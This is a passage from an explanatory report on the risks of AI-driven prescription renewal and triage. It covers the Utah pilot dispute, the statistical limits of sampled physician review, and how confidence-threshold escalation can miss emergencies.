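In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every refill needs a new clinical assessment, because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

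Part of this dispute is about missing information. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider. Without that record, the AI depends largely on what patients remember to mention. A patient who forgets a recent kidney test could give consistent answers that trigger none of the escalation rules.

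The planned reviews can catch common errors but not rare ones. If doctors find no harmful renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the 3/n rule. After 1,250 patients without one, it could be as high as about 0.24%. If the system then handles 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is harmful, a random 5% review would include, on average, one harmful renewal every two months and miss about 19 others.

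Agreement between the AI and the doctors, the pilot's main measure of quality, could also be inflated because doctors who review the AI's decisions may anchor on them.

### Emergencies behind a confident answer

A system that hands over cases only when its confidence in an answer falls below a threshold can miss an emergency, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a patient reports chest discomfort, and the system correctly estimates a 97% chance of indigestion and a 1% chance of a heart attack. With a threshold of 95%, the system answers "indigestion" and doesn't escalate the case. But if missing a heart attack costs $100,000, that 1% chance has an expected cost of $1,000, 20 times the price of a $50 consultation. If the clinician is always right, the system should escalate whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 0.05%.

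The Cedars-Sinai clinic's system estimates the need for emergency care separately from the diagnosis, but it withholds its usual recommendations only when that estimate is intermediate. If it wrongly estimates almost no chance of an emergency, it gives those recommendations, and only the video visit protects the patient. In the brain-haemorrhage study, GPT-5.5 similarly rated as low risk some patients who later developed the complication.

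A separate emergency score also depends on what the system can observe. Ge and colleagues note that ambulance crews do not always say aloud what they see, such as a patient's skin colour or a monitor reading. A text-only system may therefore miss an emergency because nobody mentioned the decisive sign. Asking fixed questions about warning signs, and escalating immediately after any worrying reply, would reduce this risk but cause more false alarms.

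Consumer chatbots do not automatically send users to a video visit. Doctronic's free chatbot, which is separate from the renewal service, had handled more than 14 million chats by the time the company made its proposal to Utah. Its users decide whether to pay $39 for a video visit with a doctor. Those who most need a doctor may be among the least likely to see one, because someone the chatbot has wrongly reassured has little reason to pay.

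Measuring how often a system misses emergencies requires many real emergencies. If one user in 200 has an emergency, a study of 12,000 users would include only about 60. Even if the system recognised all 60, its true miss rate could still be about 5%.
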